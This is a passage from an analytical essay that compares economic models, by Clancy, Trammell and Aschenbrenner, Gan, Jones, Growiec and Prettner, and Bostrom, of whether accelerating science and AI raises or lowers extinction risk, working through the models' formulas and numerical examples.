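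Clancy compares the world as it is with one in which all scientific research stops for a year. The pause delays the time of perils by a year, but it also leaves later generations slightly poorer and less healthy. The benefits of science arrive more slowly than the danger, which could spread in weeks. He estimates that a discovery takes 20 years to become an invention, and that the invention takes another 54 to reach the average person in the world.

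He explains the trade-off by imagining a parent whose child is born just as the perils begin. Let *U* be the value of a lifetime and *d* the added chance, in each year of the perils, that an engineered disease kills a given person. If science continues, the child faces one more dangerous year. If she dies in it, her own child will never be born, so the expected loss is 2*dU*. Only the grandchild lives late enough to benefit from the research. Clancy estimates that a year of science improves the grandchild's lifetime by about 0.125% through higher income and 0.26% through longer life. Science should therefore continue if:

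2*d* < 0.125% + 0.26%

This gives a limit for *d* of about 0.19% a year. Clancy's full models, which cover the whole world, give limits of about 0.13% and 0.15%. For comparison, Covid-19 killed roughly 0.1% of the world's population in 2021.

To estimate *d*, he used the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 people exchanged arguments about possible catastrophes and forecast their likelihood. Some were superforecasters, who have good records of predicting events over short periods, and others were experts in particular dangers. Clancy converted the median forecasts into yearly risks:

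| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added yearly chance of dying (*d*) | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Return on $1 of science, ignoring extinction | 68 | 48 |
| Added yearly chance of human extinction | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 4,375 |
| Value of the future above which a pause is better | 19,000 to 91,000 years | 95 to 472 years |

A return of 68 means a dollar spent on science does 68 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. These returns come from the model Clancy prefers, in which medical progress gradually slows; his simpler model gives 326 and 239. Both groups' values of *d* are far below the limit, so if the worst engineered diseases could do was kill large numbers of people, science would be well worth the danger.

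Extinction makes the answer much less clear. The last row measures the future in years of wellbeing at today's level for everyone on Earth. It excludes the period in which past trends continue, which Clancy gives a 2% chance of ending each year. On the experts' forecast, pausing science is better if the future beyond that period is worth more than about 500 years. On the superforecasters' forecast, it would have to be worth tens of thousands. Cowen's 750 years would therefore favour a pause only on the experts' forecast, while Bostrom's billions would favour one on either. Clancy notes that even a one in a trillion chance of settling the galaxy could be enough to favour a pause.

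### Whose forecasts to trust

Clancy thinks the superforecasters are probably right. He points out that participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts tended to expect less risk. Among superforecasters, the best fifth at this put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst fifth put it at 7%. He takes the best predictors' accuracy as a sign that they understood the opposing arguments better. But people with ordinary opinions may find it easier to guess what others think, which doesn't make their opinions true.

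His second reason is that people who fear AI also seem to fear unrelated disasters. The most worried third of participants put the chance that an asteroid or some other natural disaster would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 0.14%, while the least worried third put it at 0.01%. AI is hardly going to make an asteroid strike more likely, so Clancy suspects that pessimists are drawn to studying catastrophes. The gap is good evidence that temperament affects the forecasts, though it doesn't show which temperament leads to more accurate ones.

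He also mentions that in an earlier project, experts' middle estimates implied about 2.75 biological attacks by the groups in question between 2013 and 2022, when apparently only one took place. Later results from the tournament give this argument little support. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 questions whose answers are now known. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more badly. For example, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Forecasters' accuracy on these questions had no clear connection with their beliefs about long-term risk.

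In a later test, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, superforecasters predicted more accurately than biosecurity and virology experts how much language models would help people with laboratory work. But predicting extinction is a very different task, and the most important numbers in Clancy's report are among the least tested. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* explains that the organisers left extinction from engineered diseases out of the main tournament and asked about it in a separate survey, because they feared spreading dangerous information.

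Clancy gives the experts a 25% chance of being right. Even if they are, he sees a 50% chance that biologists have already made the dangerous discoveries, in which case a pause would come too late and we would only lose the benefits of science. He also sees a 50% chance that faster science would reduce the danger, since researchers turn quickly to new threats, as they did with AIDS and Covid-19. That leaves about a 6% chance (25% × 50% × 50%) that faster science isn't worth the risk of extinction. He recommends speeding up science in general and working separately to make it safer.

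This is a sensible policy for a research funder, but 6% is not small enough to settle the matter, as Clancy recognises. A 6% chance that the experts' estimate of extinction risk is right still implies a risk about nine times the superforecasters' estimate. If we counted that risk in full and ignored any safety that faster science might bring, a pause would become better once the future was worth between 2,000 and 10,000 years. Many people expect humanity to last longer than that.

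His favourable verdict also doesn't carry over to AI. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The best generalist forecasters gave similar answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. If AI is what makes these weapons obtainable, pausing university biology would achieve little, so the case for funding it is stronger than Clancy's main figures suggest. The same evidence is a reason for caution about AI, the technology that e/acc supporters most want to accelerate.

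## Trammell and Aschenbrenner: whether faster growth lowers the risk of extinction

Clancy weighs the benefits of science against the danger it brings. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment firm, argue that faster progress may also reduce the danger. They object that economists usually assume a society would be perfectly safe if it stopped advancing, when a country that stops inventing things still has its nuclear weapons. Once we allow for dangers that already exist, they say, the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Below that rate, on their account, faster growth makes people both richer and safer.

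If Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right, people who share Bostrom's fear of extinction should often want faster growth, and the trade-off between growth and risk that the economist Chad Jones studies would often disappear.

Aschenbrenner began this work as a summer research fellow at Oxford, under Trammell's supervision. He posted *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* to an online forum as leopold (2019), asking readers to comment on a first draft. Danger came from how much people consume in that draft, but in later versions it comes from the level of technology or from how fast technology changes.

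### The area under the hazard curve

The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. In the simplest model, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) set out in a draft of the paper, it depends only on the level of technology, *A*. Each level includes things that endanger us, such as the ability to engineer viruses, and things that protect us, such as vaccines, so the hazard rate δ(*A*) may rise or fall as technology advances. If we plot it against time, the area under the curve is the cumulative risk, *X*, and this determines the probability *S* that humanity never suffers such a catastrophe:

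*X* = ∫ δ(*A*) d*t*

*S* = e<sup>−*X*</sup>

Suppose we spend 100 years with today's technology, at a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, and then 30 years with more dangerous technology, at 1% a year, before we invent defences that make us safe for good. The cumulative risk is 100 × 0.001 + 30 × 0.01, or 0.4, and the chance of survival is about 67%.

If technology advances twice as fast, we still pass through both periods, but they last 50 and 15 years. The cumulative risk falls to 0.2, and the chance of survival rises to 82%.

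A change of variable shows why this works in general. If technology advances at a speed *v*, crossing a small step d*A* takes d*A*/*v* years, so we can add up the risk level by level instead of year by year:

*X* = ∫ (δ(*A*) / *v*) d*A*

The speed is in the denominator, so crossing any level faster reduces the area, even if the next level is more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this kind of danger state risk, because it comes from being in a certain state of technology. Someone walking under a cliff where rocks keep falling faces a similar risk, and can reduce it by walking faster.

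People living through faster progress might not see it as safer. In the example, they reach the dangerous period after 50 years instead of 100. Over the next 65 years, their chance of catastrophe is about 18%, compared with 6% at the normal speed. In slides for a conference talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore accept that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. A person-affecting view, which seemed to favour haste, can also favour delay, because people alive today would live through the dangerous period.

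Stopping altogether would leave the hazard rate at 0.1% a year for ever. After 400 years, humanity would have faced as much risk as if it had gone through the dangerous period, and it would eventually go extinct. This is why Aschenbrenner writes in *The Risks of Stagnation* that "it is stagnation that is risky".

A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* replies that stagnation might still be better if the coming peak in risk is high enough. Suppose the dangerous period carried a hazard rate of 10% a year. Going through it at the normal speed would carry a cumulative risk of 3.1, which leaves a 4.5% chance of survival. A stagnant society could last 3,100 years before it had run the same risk, so stagnation is better unless we care a great deal about what happens after that. But if we are going to go through the dangerous period anyway, doubling the speed raises our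 chance of survival to 21%.

This all assumes the danger eventually falls towards zero. If the hazard rate settles at 1% a year for ever, the area under the curve is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that acceleration can't make catastrophe more likely in that case, but acknowledge that it can make it come sooner. A civilisation that stays at 0.1% a year lasts a thousand years on average, while one that hurries to a permanent 1% lasts about a hundred.

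### Whether safety will come

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations pass through a "time of perils", when they have the power to destroy themselves but haven't yet learned to control it. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, doubts that we have good evidence for this. People who think humanity is in great danger usually blame powerful new technology. But future technology will be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests the danger will grow.

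Sagan and Ord hope that we will become wiser, but Thorstad replies that they don't explain how wisdom would reduce the danger as much as their argument requires. For example, China and India each have more than 15% of the world's people, so if either government came to care about everyone equally, it would have fewer than seven times as many people to protect as it does now. That would help, but Thorstad thinks the danger has to fall many times further.

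The length of the dangerous period also matters. Thorstad compares a man who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with a man who faces the same daily risk for a year. Halving the time in danger would raise the first man's chance of surviving from 64% to 80%, but the second man would still almost certainly die. Acceleration likewise does little for a civilisation that faces a high risk for a long time.

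Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't rely on wisdom. They think that people will buy more safety as they get richer, because safety is a luxury. In their model, a planner chooses how much income to give up for it, either by paying for things like disease detection or by banning dangerous ways of producing goods. If *x* is the share of potential income that people still consume, the hazard rate is:

δ = *c* × *A*<sup>α</sup> × *x*<sup>β</sup>

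Here *c* is a constant, and *A* now measures potential income as well as technology. In their simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles potential income and people consume all of it, the hazard rate doubles. If they instead keep consumption the same and spend the whole gain on safety, *x* halves, and so does the hazard rate.

How much they choose to spend depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them. Economists measure this with a number, γ. When γ is 1, satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so each doubling adds the same amount. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which means that each doubling adds less than the last. If we call the income at which life is barely worth living 1, and the satisfaction it brings zero, their formula gives:

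| Income | Satisfaction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 |
| 16 | 1.5 |
| 64 | 1.75 |
| 256 | 1.875 |

Someone with an income of 64 would gain only 0.125 units of utility by quadrupling it but would lose 1.75 by dying, so she has good reason to spend most of any pay rise on staying alive.

As a result, the hazard rate rises while people are poor enough to accept dangerous technologies for more income, and then falls. This is called a Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets. Some economists think pollution follows a similar path, in which countries foul their rivers as they industrialise and clean them up once they can afford to. In the model, expecting faster growth also lowers the risk before anyone is richer, because a better future is more worth protecting now.

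The simulation begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. In the simulation, the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall around 2049. Humanity has a 65% chance of surviving from now on, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By Bostrom's formula, a gain of that size would offset a delay of nearly 11 million years if the future could last a billion years.

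These figures illustrate the argument but don't show how much danger we are in. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose their parameters so that today's hazard rate would match a figure the economist Nicholas Stern used in 2007. Cutting the hazard rate by 3% at every date would also gain slightly more than the 0.7 points that come from moving the world's technology ahead by ten years, and seems easier to do. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that encouraging vaccines and discouraging tools for engineering viruses may do more good than changing the speed of all research.

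The value of γ matters even more than the hazard rate. In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. If satisfaction follows the logarithm of income, as many surveys suggest, γ is exactly 1. People still spend more on safety as they get richer, but the danger falls too slowly for humanity to survive indefinitely. With the other figures in the simulation, the chance that civilisation had survived would eventually halve each time its age doubled. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prefer a higher γ, perhaps rightly, because of other evidence, including studies of how people save and work. But an accelerationist who uses the logarithm to argue that growth keeps making rich people happier can't also assume a higher γ to argue that it keeps us safe.

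### Rivals, bad policy and slow safety measures

The planner in the model acts for the whole world. Carl Shulman, a researcher on catastrophic risks, thinks this assumes away nearly all of the problem. A reader of leopold's forum thread quotes Shulman's objection. A single planner would spend nothing on detonating nuclear bombs in a war, so there would be no nuclear arsenals. Real governments build them because they fear being conquered, and they may go on doing so however rich they become. Even the largest country contains only a fraction of the people its safety spending protects, so it has too little reason to pay. Shulman adds that governments should have prepared for the next coronavirus after SARS, but they didn't prepare enough to stop Covid-19.

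The history of nuclear weapons supports him. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 today. Trammell and Aschenbrenner would predict a rise followed by a fall, but wealth doesn't explain the fall very well. Russia dismantled thousands of warheads in the 1990s while its economy was shrinking. The end of the Cold War probably mattered much more.

Thorstad raises similar doubts in *High risk, low reward*. Voters and politicians often neglect the distant future, and each country would prefer others to pay for the world's safety. He adds that spending on safety can sometimes increase the danger. A machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it, and Ord and others think developing such a machine would be a bad idea for this reason.

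Thorstad, who was criticising Aschenbrenner's early model, also objected that the greatest dangers come from technology, not consumption. The newer model answers that objection by treating technology as the source of risk. It doesn't fully answer the point about asteroids, because it assumes that β is greater than α, meaning a richer society can always spend enough on safety to more than offset the danger from its new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that if this is false, a catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero.

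Trammell and Aschenbrenner also acknowledge bad policy. They cite *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, in which Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should do much more, even by the cost-benefit tests they already use for other decisions. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates what we give up for safety, because it leaves out the cost of regulations and of measures that also prevent smaller disasters.

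They reply that the planner can care far more about the present than about the distant future and still spend more on safety as she gets richer. Slowing down would reduce the total risk only if bad policy were "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh this benefit. This is a fair answer to the complaint that politicians are short-sighted. It is a weaker answer to Shulman, because governments have always feared one another, and growth gives them more to spend on weapons as well as on safety.

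Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which faster growth raises the risk of catastrophe, because safety measures improve on a fixed timetable whatever happens to technology. Suppose a worldwide system for stopping epidemics will be ready in 2050. If the ability to design deadly viruses arrives in 2040, we face ten years of danger. If faster progress brings it forward to 2030, we face twenty. With a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, the total risk rises from about 10% to 18%.

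In their version, the hazard rate after *t* years is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor:

δ = *A* × 1/(1 + *t*)<sup>2</sup>

If technology grows as (1 + *t*)<sup>0.5</sup>, the hazard rate falls as 1/(1 + *t*)<sup>1.5</sup>. The area under the hazard curve is 2, so the chance of survival is about 14%. If technology grows as (1 + *t*)<sup>1.5</sup>, the hazard rate falls as 1/(1 + *t*)<sup>0.5</sup>. The world still gets safer every year, but so slowly that the area is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

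Many protections probably develop at a pace that doesn't depend on technological growth. Two hostile governments may need decades to trust each other enough to sign a treaty and let in inspectors, and faster computers won't necessarily shorten that time.

### Danger from the change itself

The dangers discussed so far come from living with technologies that already exist. Transition risk comes from introducing new ones, as when a laboratory tries an experiment for the first time. Faster growth can shorten the time people are exposed to the dangers of existing technologies, but it doesn't reduce the number of risky experiments, just as running across a minefield doesn't reduce the number of mines you have to step over.

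The forum commenter riceissa made a similar point with the old puzzle of whether to walk or run in the rain. If the raindrops hung motionless, you would get equally wet either way. Ord's end date can move with progress for the same reason.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner make transition risk depend on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years, so nothing changes. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed makes each year four times as dangerous, perhaps because hurried researchers make more mistakes. Starting with a cumulative risk of 0.4 and a 67% chance of survival, doubling the speed would have these effects if nobody changed their safety policy:

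| ζ | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (state risk only) | 0.2 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 45% |

If all the danger is transition risk, stopping completely is the safest choice, because we never take the later steps.

A good safety policy can strengthen the case for speed. Monitoring sewage for new viruses protects against several risky experiments, so a society that runs those experiments in the same year pays for the monitoring only once. But if each laboratory needs its own protective equipment, running the experiments together saves nothing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their model exaggerates this advantage, and they don't present the model as a thorough study of transition risk.

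In the May 2020 forum discussion, Trammell conceded that the real hazard rate depends partly on "experiments that might go wrong", but he guessed that most of today's danger comes from things like existing nuclear weapons. He thought that if the current hazard rate were 1% a century, halting growth might lower it to 0.8%. He explained that Ord's much higher estimate for the whole century mostly reflects technologies that don't exist yet.

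Suppose this 80:20 split held throughout the dangerous period, and that ζ is 2. If *v* is the speed of progress compared with today's, the cumulative risk in the example becomes:

*X* = 0.32/*v* + 0.08 × *v*

The risk is lowest when *v* is 2, so the safest speed is twice today's. If new experiments accounted for 80% of the danger instead of 20%, the safest speed would be half of today's.

Both answers are consistent with what Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in the 2025 version. In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, they explain that transition risk can limit the safest growth rate, but the rate stays positive "as long as there is any state risk at all". Web Smith, the business writer who wrote the 2PM post, takes this to mean that risk is "outrun". But a positive growth rate may still be lower than the present one, so the result is a good argument against stopping progress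 forever, which hardly anyone proposes, and a much weaker argument against slowing it down.

### Speeding up AI alone

*AI acceleration*, published in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, uses the 2024 draft to argue that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". The draft doesn't support this, because its simplest result applies only when everything that affects the danger speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say nothing can be concluded from that result about speeding up some technologies without the others.

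Supporters could reply that AI is a special case because it speeds up other research, including research on vaccines and AI safety, and that this may turn out to be its greatest benefit. But safety work may not speed up as much as other research. In the forum thread, riceissa mentions the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that the work of building an unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than the work of building a safe one. If so, adding a million AI researchers would speed up work on unsafe AI more.

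Wealth also reduces the risk slowly. In the 2024 simulation, the hazard rate eventually falls by about 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. If superintelligence arrives within a few decades, the extra safety that growth is supposed to bring will come too late. Models that consider only AI can therefore give the opposite result. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), a representative person who weighs the benefits of transformative AI against the risk of extinction spends heavily on safety, and in some cases would prefer not to develop it at all.

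Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, applies the distinction between state risk and transition risk to a pause. In Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a leading company takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates programming to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, the chance that humans permanently lose control is 75%, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the company pauses for the first 12 months and moves its research computers to safety work, the chance falls to 15%. The pause lowers the risk much less if what researchers learn about today's models doesn't apply to later ones.

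A pause in which safety researchers learn nothing raises the risk, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner would expect, because the existing AI remains dangerous during it. But in Gan's example, a useless pause at the start adds only about 0.03 to the cumulative risk, while the successful one cuts it from about 1.4 to 0.16. Near the end of the 18 months, a useless pause adds more risk than a successful one removes, because the AI is already dangerous and few risky steps remain.

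The example depends heavily on the 75% and on how quickly safety research works, which Gan says nobody has measured. It also leaves out what a rival would do during the pause, although Gan limits the delay to a year because the AI Futures Project thinks a rival could catch up in about that time.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner would support measures against particular dangers if those measures don't slow general progress too much. They welcome growth partly because it should bring strict regulation sooner. They mention Andreessen's manifesto as a possible example of the view that society should never give up much income for safety, and add that nothing in their paper supports that view. In their simulation, people eventually give up most of their potential consumption to stay safe.

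## Jones and Bostrom: how much risk of extinction faster progress is worth

Trammell and Aschenbrenner hope that growth will make us safer. If faster AI makes us less safe instead, we have to decide how much danger its benefits are worth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Chad Jones (2023) treats this as a problem in ordinary economics. He imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year, about five times as fast as the American economy has grown over the past 150 years, but that also has a small chance of killing everyone in each year it runs. He then works out how long we should leave it on.

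### The value of a year of life

Let *g* be the growth rate and δ the yearly risk. If the AI runs for *T* years, consumption per person rises from *c*<sub>0</sub> to *c* = *c*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>*gT*</sup>, and the chance that humanity survives is e<sup>−δ*T*</sup>. To keep the model simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, after which consumption stays the same for ever. If *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction people get from consuming *c*, and death counts as zero, the aim is to make this as large as possible:

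e<sup>−δ*T*</sup> × *u*(*c*)

Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by *g* × *c*. Each extra dollar brings a satisfaction of *u*′(*c*), so the gain is *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*). The cost is a probability δ of losing everything, or δ × *u*(*c*). We should switch the AI off when the two are equal, which happens when:

*u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*) = *g* / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones starts with the value of about $10 million that American policymakers assign to a life. Spread over 40 remaining years, this is $250,000 a year, or roughly six times what the average American consumes annually. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the right side is 10. The left side is smaller, so we should turn the AI on. The left side rises as people get richer, because safety is a luxury good, and we should stop when it reaches 10.

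How soon that happens depends again on γ, the measure of how quickly extra money loses its value. If γ is 1, the value of a year of life follows the logarithm of consumption. To raise it from 6 to 10, the logarithm has to rise by 4, which means multiplying consumption by e<sup>4</sup>, or about 55. If γ is 2 and we call today's consumption 1, the value of a year is 7*c* − 1. It reaches 10 when *c* is only 1.57. These are the results for a yearly risk of 1%:

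| γ | Years the AI runs | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

At a yearly risk of 2%, *g*/δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so we should shut the AI down at once for any of these values of γ.

Jones says he made up the yearly risks of 1% and 2%, and he thinks either could be right. If γ is 1, doubling the risk from 1% to 2% changes the optimal choice in his model from accepting a one-in-three chance of human extinction to accepting none. An accelerationist who wants to use this model therefore needs an estimate of the yearly risk that is accurate to within a factor of two, which nobody has.

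The answer also differs from person to person. When γ is 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 years of her own consumption. She would run the AI even at a yearly risk of 2%, and keep it on until her consumption had risen by 71%. Most people in the world are poorer than she is. But a catastrophe would kill rich and poor alike, so no single decision about how long to run the AI suits both groups.

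### Why longer lives change the answer

In a second model, Jones makes the danger a single risk that comes when we adopt the AI. Growth then rises from 2% to 10% a year for good. He also considers an AI that cures diseases, halving the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100. These are the highest risks of extinction worth taking:

| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and lives twice as long |
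|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Jones explains the jump by saying that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units". He discounts the future at 1% a year. With a death rate of 1%, the total rate is 2%, and an endless stream of years is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years today. If the death rate falls to 0.5%, the stream is worth 1/0.015, or about 67 years. Even if nobody became any richer, it would make sense to risk the 50 years to gain the 67 as long as the chance of extinction was below 25%. In this model a second century of life is as good as the first, apart from the discounting, whereas a second car is worth less to most people than the first.

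Growth can't have the same effect when γ is above 1, because satisfaction then has an upper limit. Jones calculates that if γ is 2, even an AI offering infinite consumption would justify only a 7% risk of extinction. If γ is 1 or less, it would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a conclusion he finds unappealing. I expect most people would agree with him.

This makes the medical case for fast AI much stronger than the economic one. If γ is 2, someone who expects AI to make us rich but not to keep us alive longer should refuse a 5% risk of extinction. Andreessen's emphasis on lives saved is therefore a better defense of taking such a risk than Cowen's emphasis on compound growth, provided the cures arrive.

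Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction, depending on whether people also live longer. When Jones lowers the discount rate in the case of infinite consumption, with γ at 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7% to 3% if lifespans stay the same. If lifespans double, it rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would also live longer. He gives a simpler example in which the same number of people are born each year and nothing is discounted. Doubling their lifespans doubles the total amount of life, so a utilitarian would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction to achieve it.

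But these are choices between using the AI now and never using it. Someone who doesn't discount the future loses very little by waiting fifty years for a safer version, as Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste*. Jones accepts that it may be best to wait while the risk can still fall, and says his calculations apply once it can't fall any further.

He also points out that his model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's risk of dying is the same. Many people think the chance of extinction is far worse, and on that view all of these figures should be lower.

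### A limit of 0.28%

Growiec and Prettner study a similar choice and find a much stricter limit on acceptable risk. In their main example, AI that can do all human work raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, the discount rate is 3%, and γ is 1.5. Under these assumptions, a planner acting for humanity should accept an immediate risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28%. The limit is 45% if γ is 1 and about one in 87,000 if γ is 2.

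They also consider dangers that come later, such as an AI that starts with good goals but can't correct them when circumstances change. If AI were certain to kill everyone eventually, the planner in the main example would still build it as long as extinction was at least 196 years away. If the yearly danger kept rising as people consumed more, the planner would never build it.

A limit of 0.28% would rule out almost any gamble, but it depends on how far consumption today exceeds the level at which life is barely worth living. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. When γ is 1.5, this ratio puts satisfaction within half a percent of its ceiling, so no amount of growth could add much. The same ratio makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, whereas Jones uses six. Using Jones's figure in their formula raises the limit from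 0.28% to about 16%.

A limit of 16% would still be demanding. Growiec and Prettner report that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who all run leading AI companies, have put the chance of disaster at around 10% to 25%. Some of those estimates would justify going ahead under that limit, and others would not.

### Paying for safety

Even if AI is coming, we can still pay to make it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) begins with Covid-19, which threatened to kill about 0.3% of the population. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP in response, mostly by staying at home. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average American produces in a year.

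How much we should actually spend depends on what the money achieves. If *s* is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, Jones shows that the best choice satisfies:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = η × δ × *V*

Here δ is the risk, *V* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones takes 1% for δ, 180 for *V* and 0.01 for η. Their product is 0.018, which implies spending nearly 2% of income on reducing the risk.

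This is a rough minimum. In his full model, where money could remove half of a 1% risk, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, or 8.3% if the risk is half as large. In most of the cases he tries, it is at least 1% of GDP, which for the United States would be about $300 billion a year. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI.

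Jones reaches these figures without counting future generations. Shulman and Thornley think governments need such arguments, because counting all the lives in the distant future would require extreme sacrifices from today's voters.

The weak point in Jones's argument is his value for η. His main case assumes that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the danger that money can remove, but nobody has measured this. If safety research lacks good ideas rather than money, the right amount to spend could be much lower, and in some of his cases it is zero. Still, a supporter of e/acc who thinks the danger is small but real should welcome such spending, since it needn't slow progress.

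### The surgery analogy

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues for speed on the grounds of survival instead of wealth. He sets aside future generations, whose importance he had stressed for more than twenty years, and considers only people alive now, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that everyone will also die if nobody builds it.

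Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. She may die during the operation, but without it her disease will kill her. He prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which critics often use.

He assumes that people alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% of people would die each year, and the average person would live for another 1,400 years. Suppose we must either launch it now or give it up for ever, and that launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone. Launching gives us a longer life on average if:

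(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

The conclusion depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence cured some diseases but not ageing, and people lived for another 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. It also depends on whether a year of life in the distant future matters as much to us as next year. The following limits come from Bostrom's formulas, with a discount rate of 3% where people discount:

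| Life after a successful launch | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, no discounting | 97% |
| 60 years, no discounting | 33% |
| 1,400 years, with discounting | 44% |
| 60 years, with discounting | 15% |
| 1,400 years, twice as good as life now, with discounting | 72% |

The analogy also overstates the urgency for most people. Bostrom's patient has months to live, so she can't wait long for a better surgeon. A person with 40 years left could wait longer, and Bostrom's later models allow for this.

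### How long to wait

Suppose that safety research steadily reduces the risk of a launch. If the risk is *p*<sub>0</sub> today and falls at a rate *r*, then after *t* years it is *p*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−*rt*</sup>. Meanwhile, people die at a yearly rate *m*<sub>0</sub> of 1/40, which a successful launch would reduce to *m*<sub>1</sub>, or 1/1,400. Bostrom shows that the average person lives longest if we wait for:

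*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

If this is negative, we should launch at once. The formula gives these delays:

| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
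| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches about 19%. Another year of research would then lower it by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and each of them would have had an 81% chance of a very long life, so the expected loss from waiting is about equal to the gain.

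A long wait is unnecessary if safety research is very fast and pointless if it is very slow. The first column therefore contains a disturbing result, in which launching immediately is optimal in the model despite a 50% chance that everyone will die.

That result disappears if people discount the future at 3%, which makes the best delay in the same case 29 years. Discounting reduces the value of the centuries people might gain more than the value of the years they would lose, which are mostly in the near future. If life after superintelligence would also be much better than life now, discounting can have the opposite effect, because impatient people want the better life sooner. However good that life would be, waiting may still be right, since a delay can raise our chance of ever reaching it.

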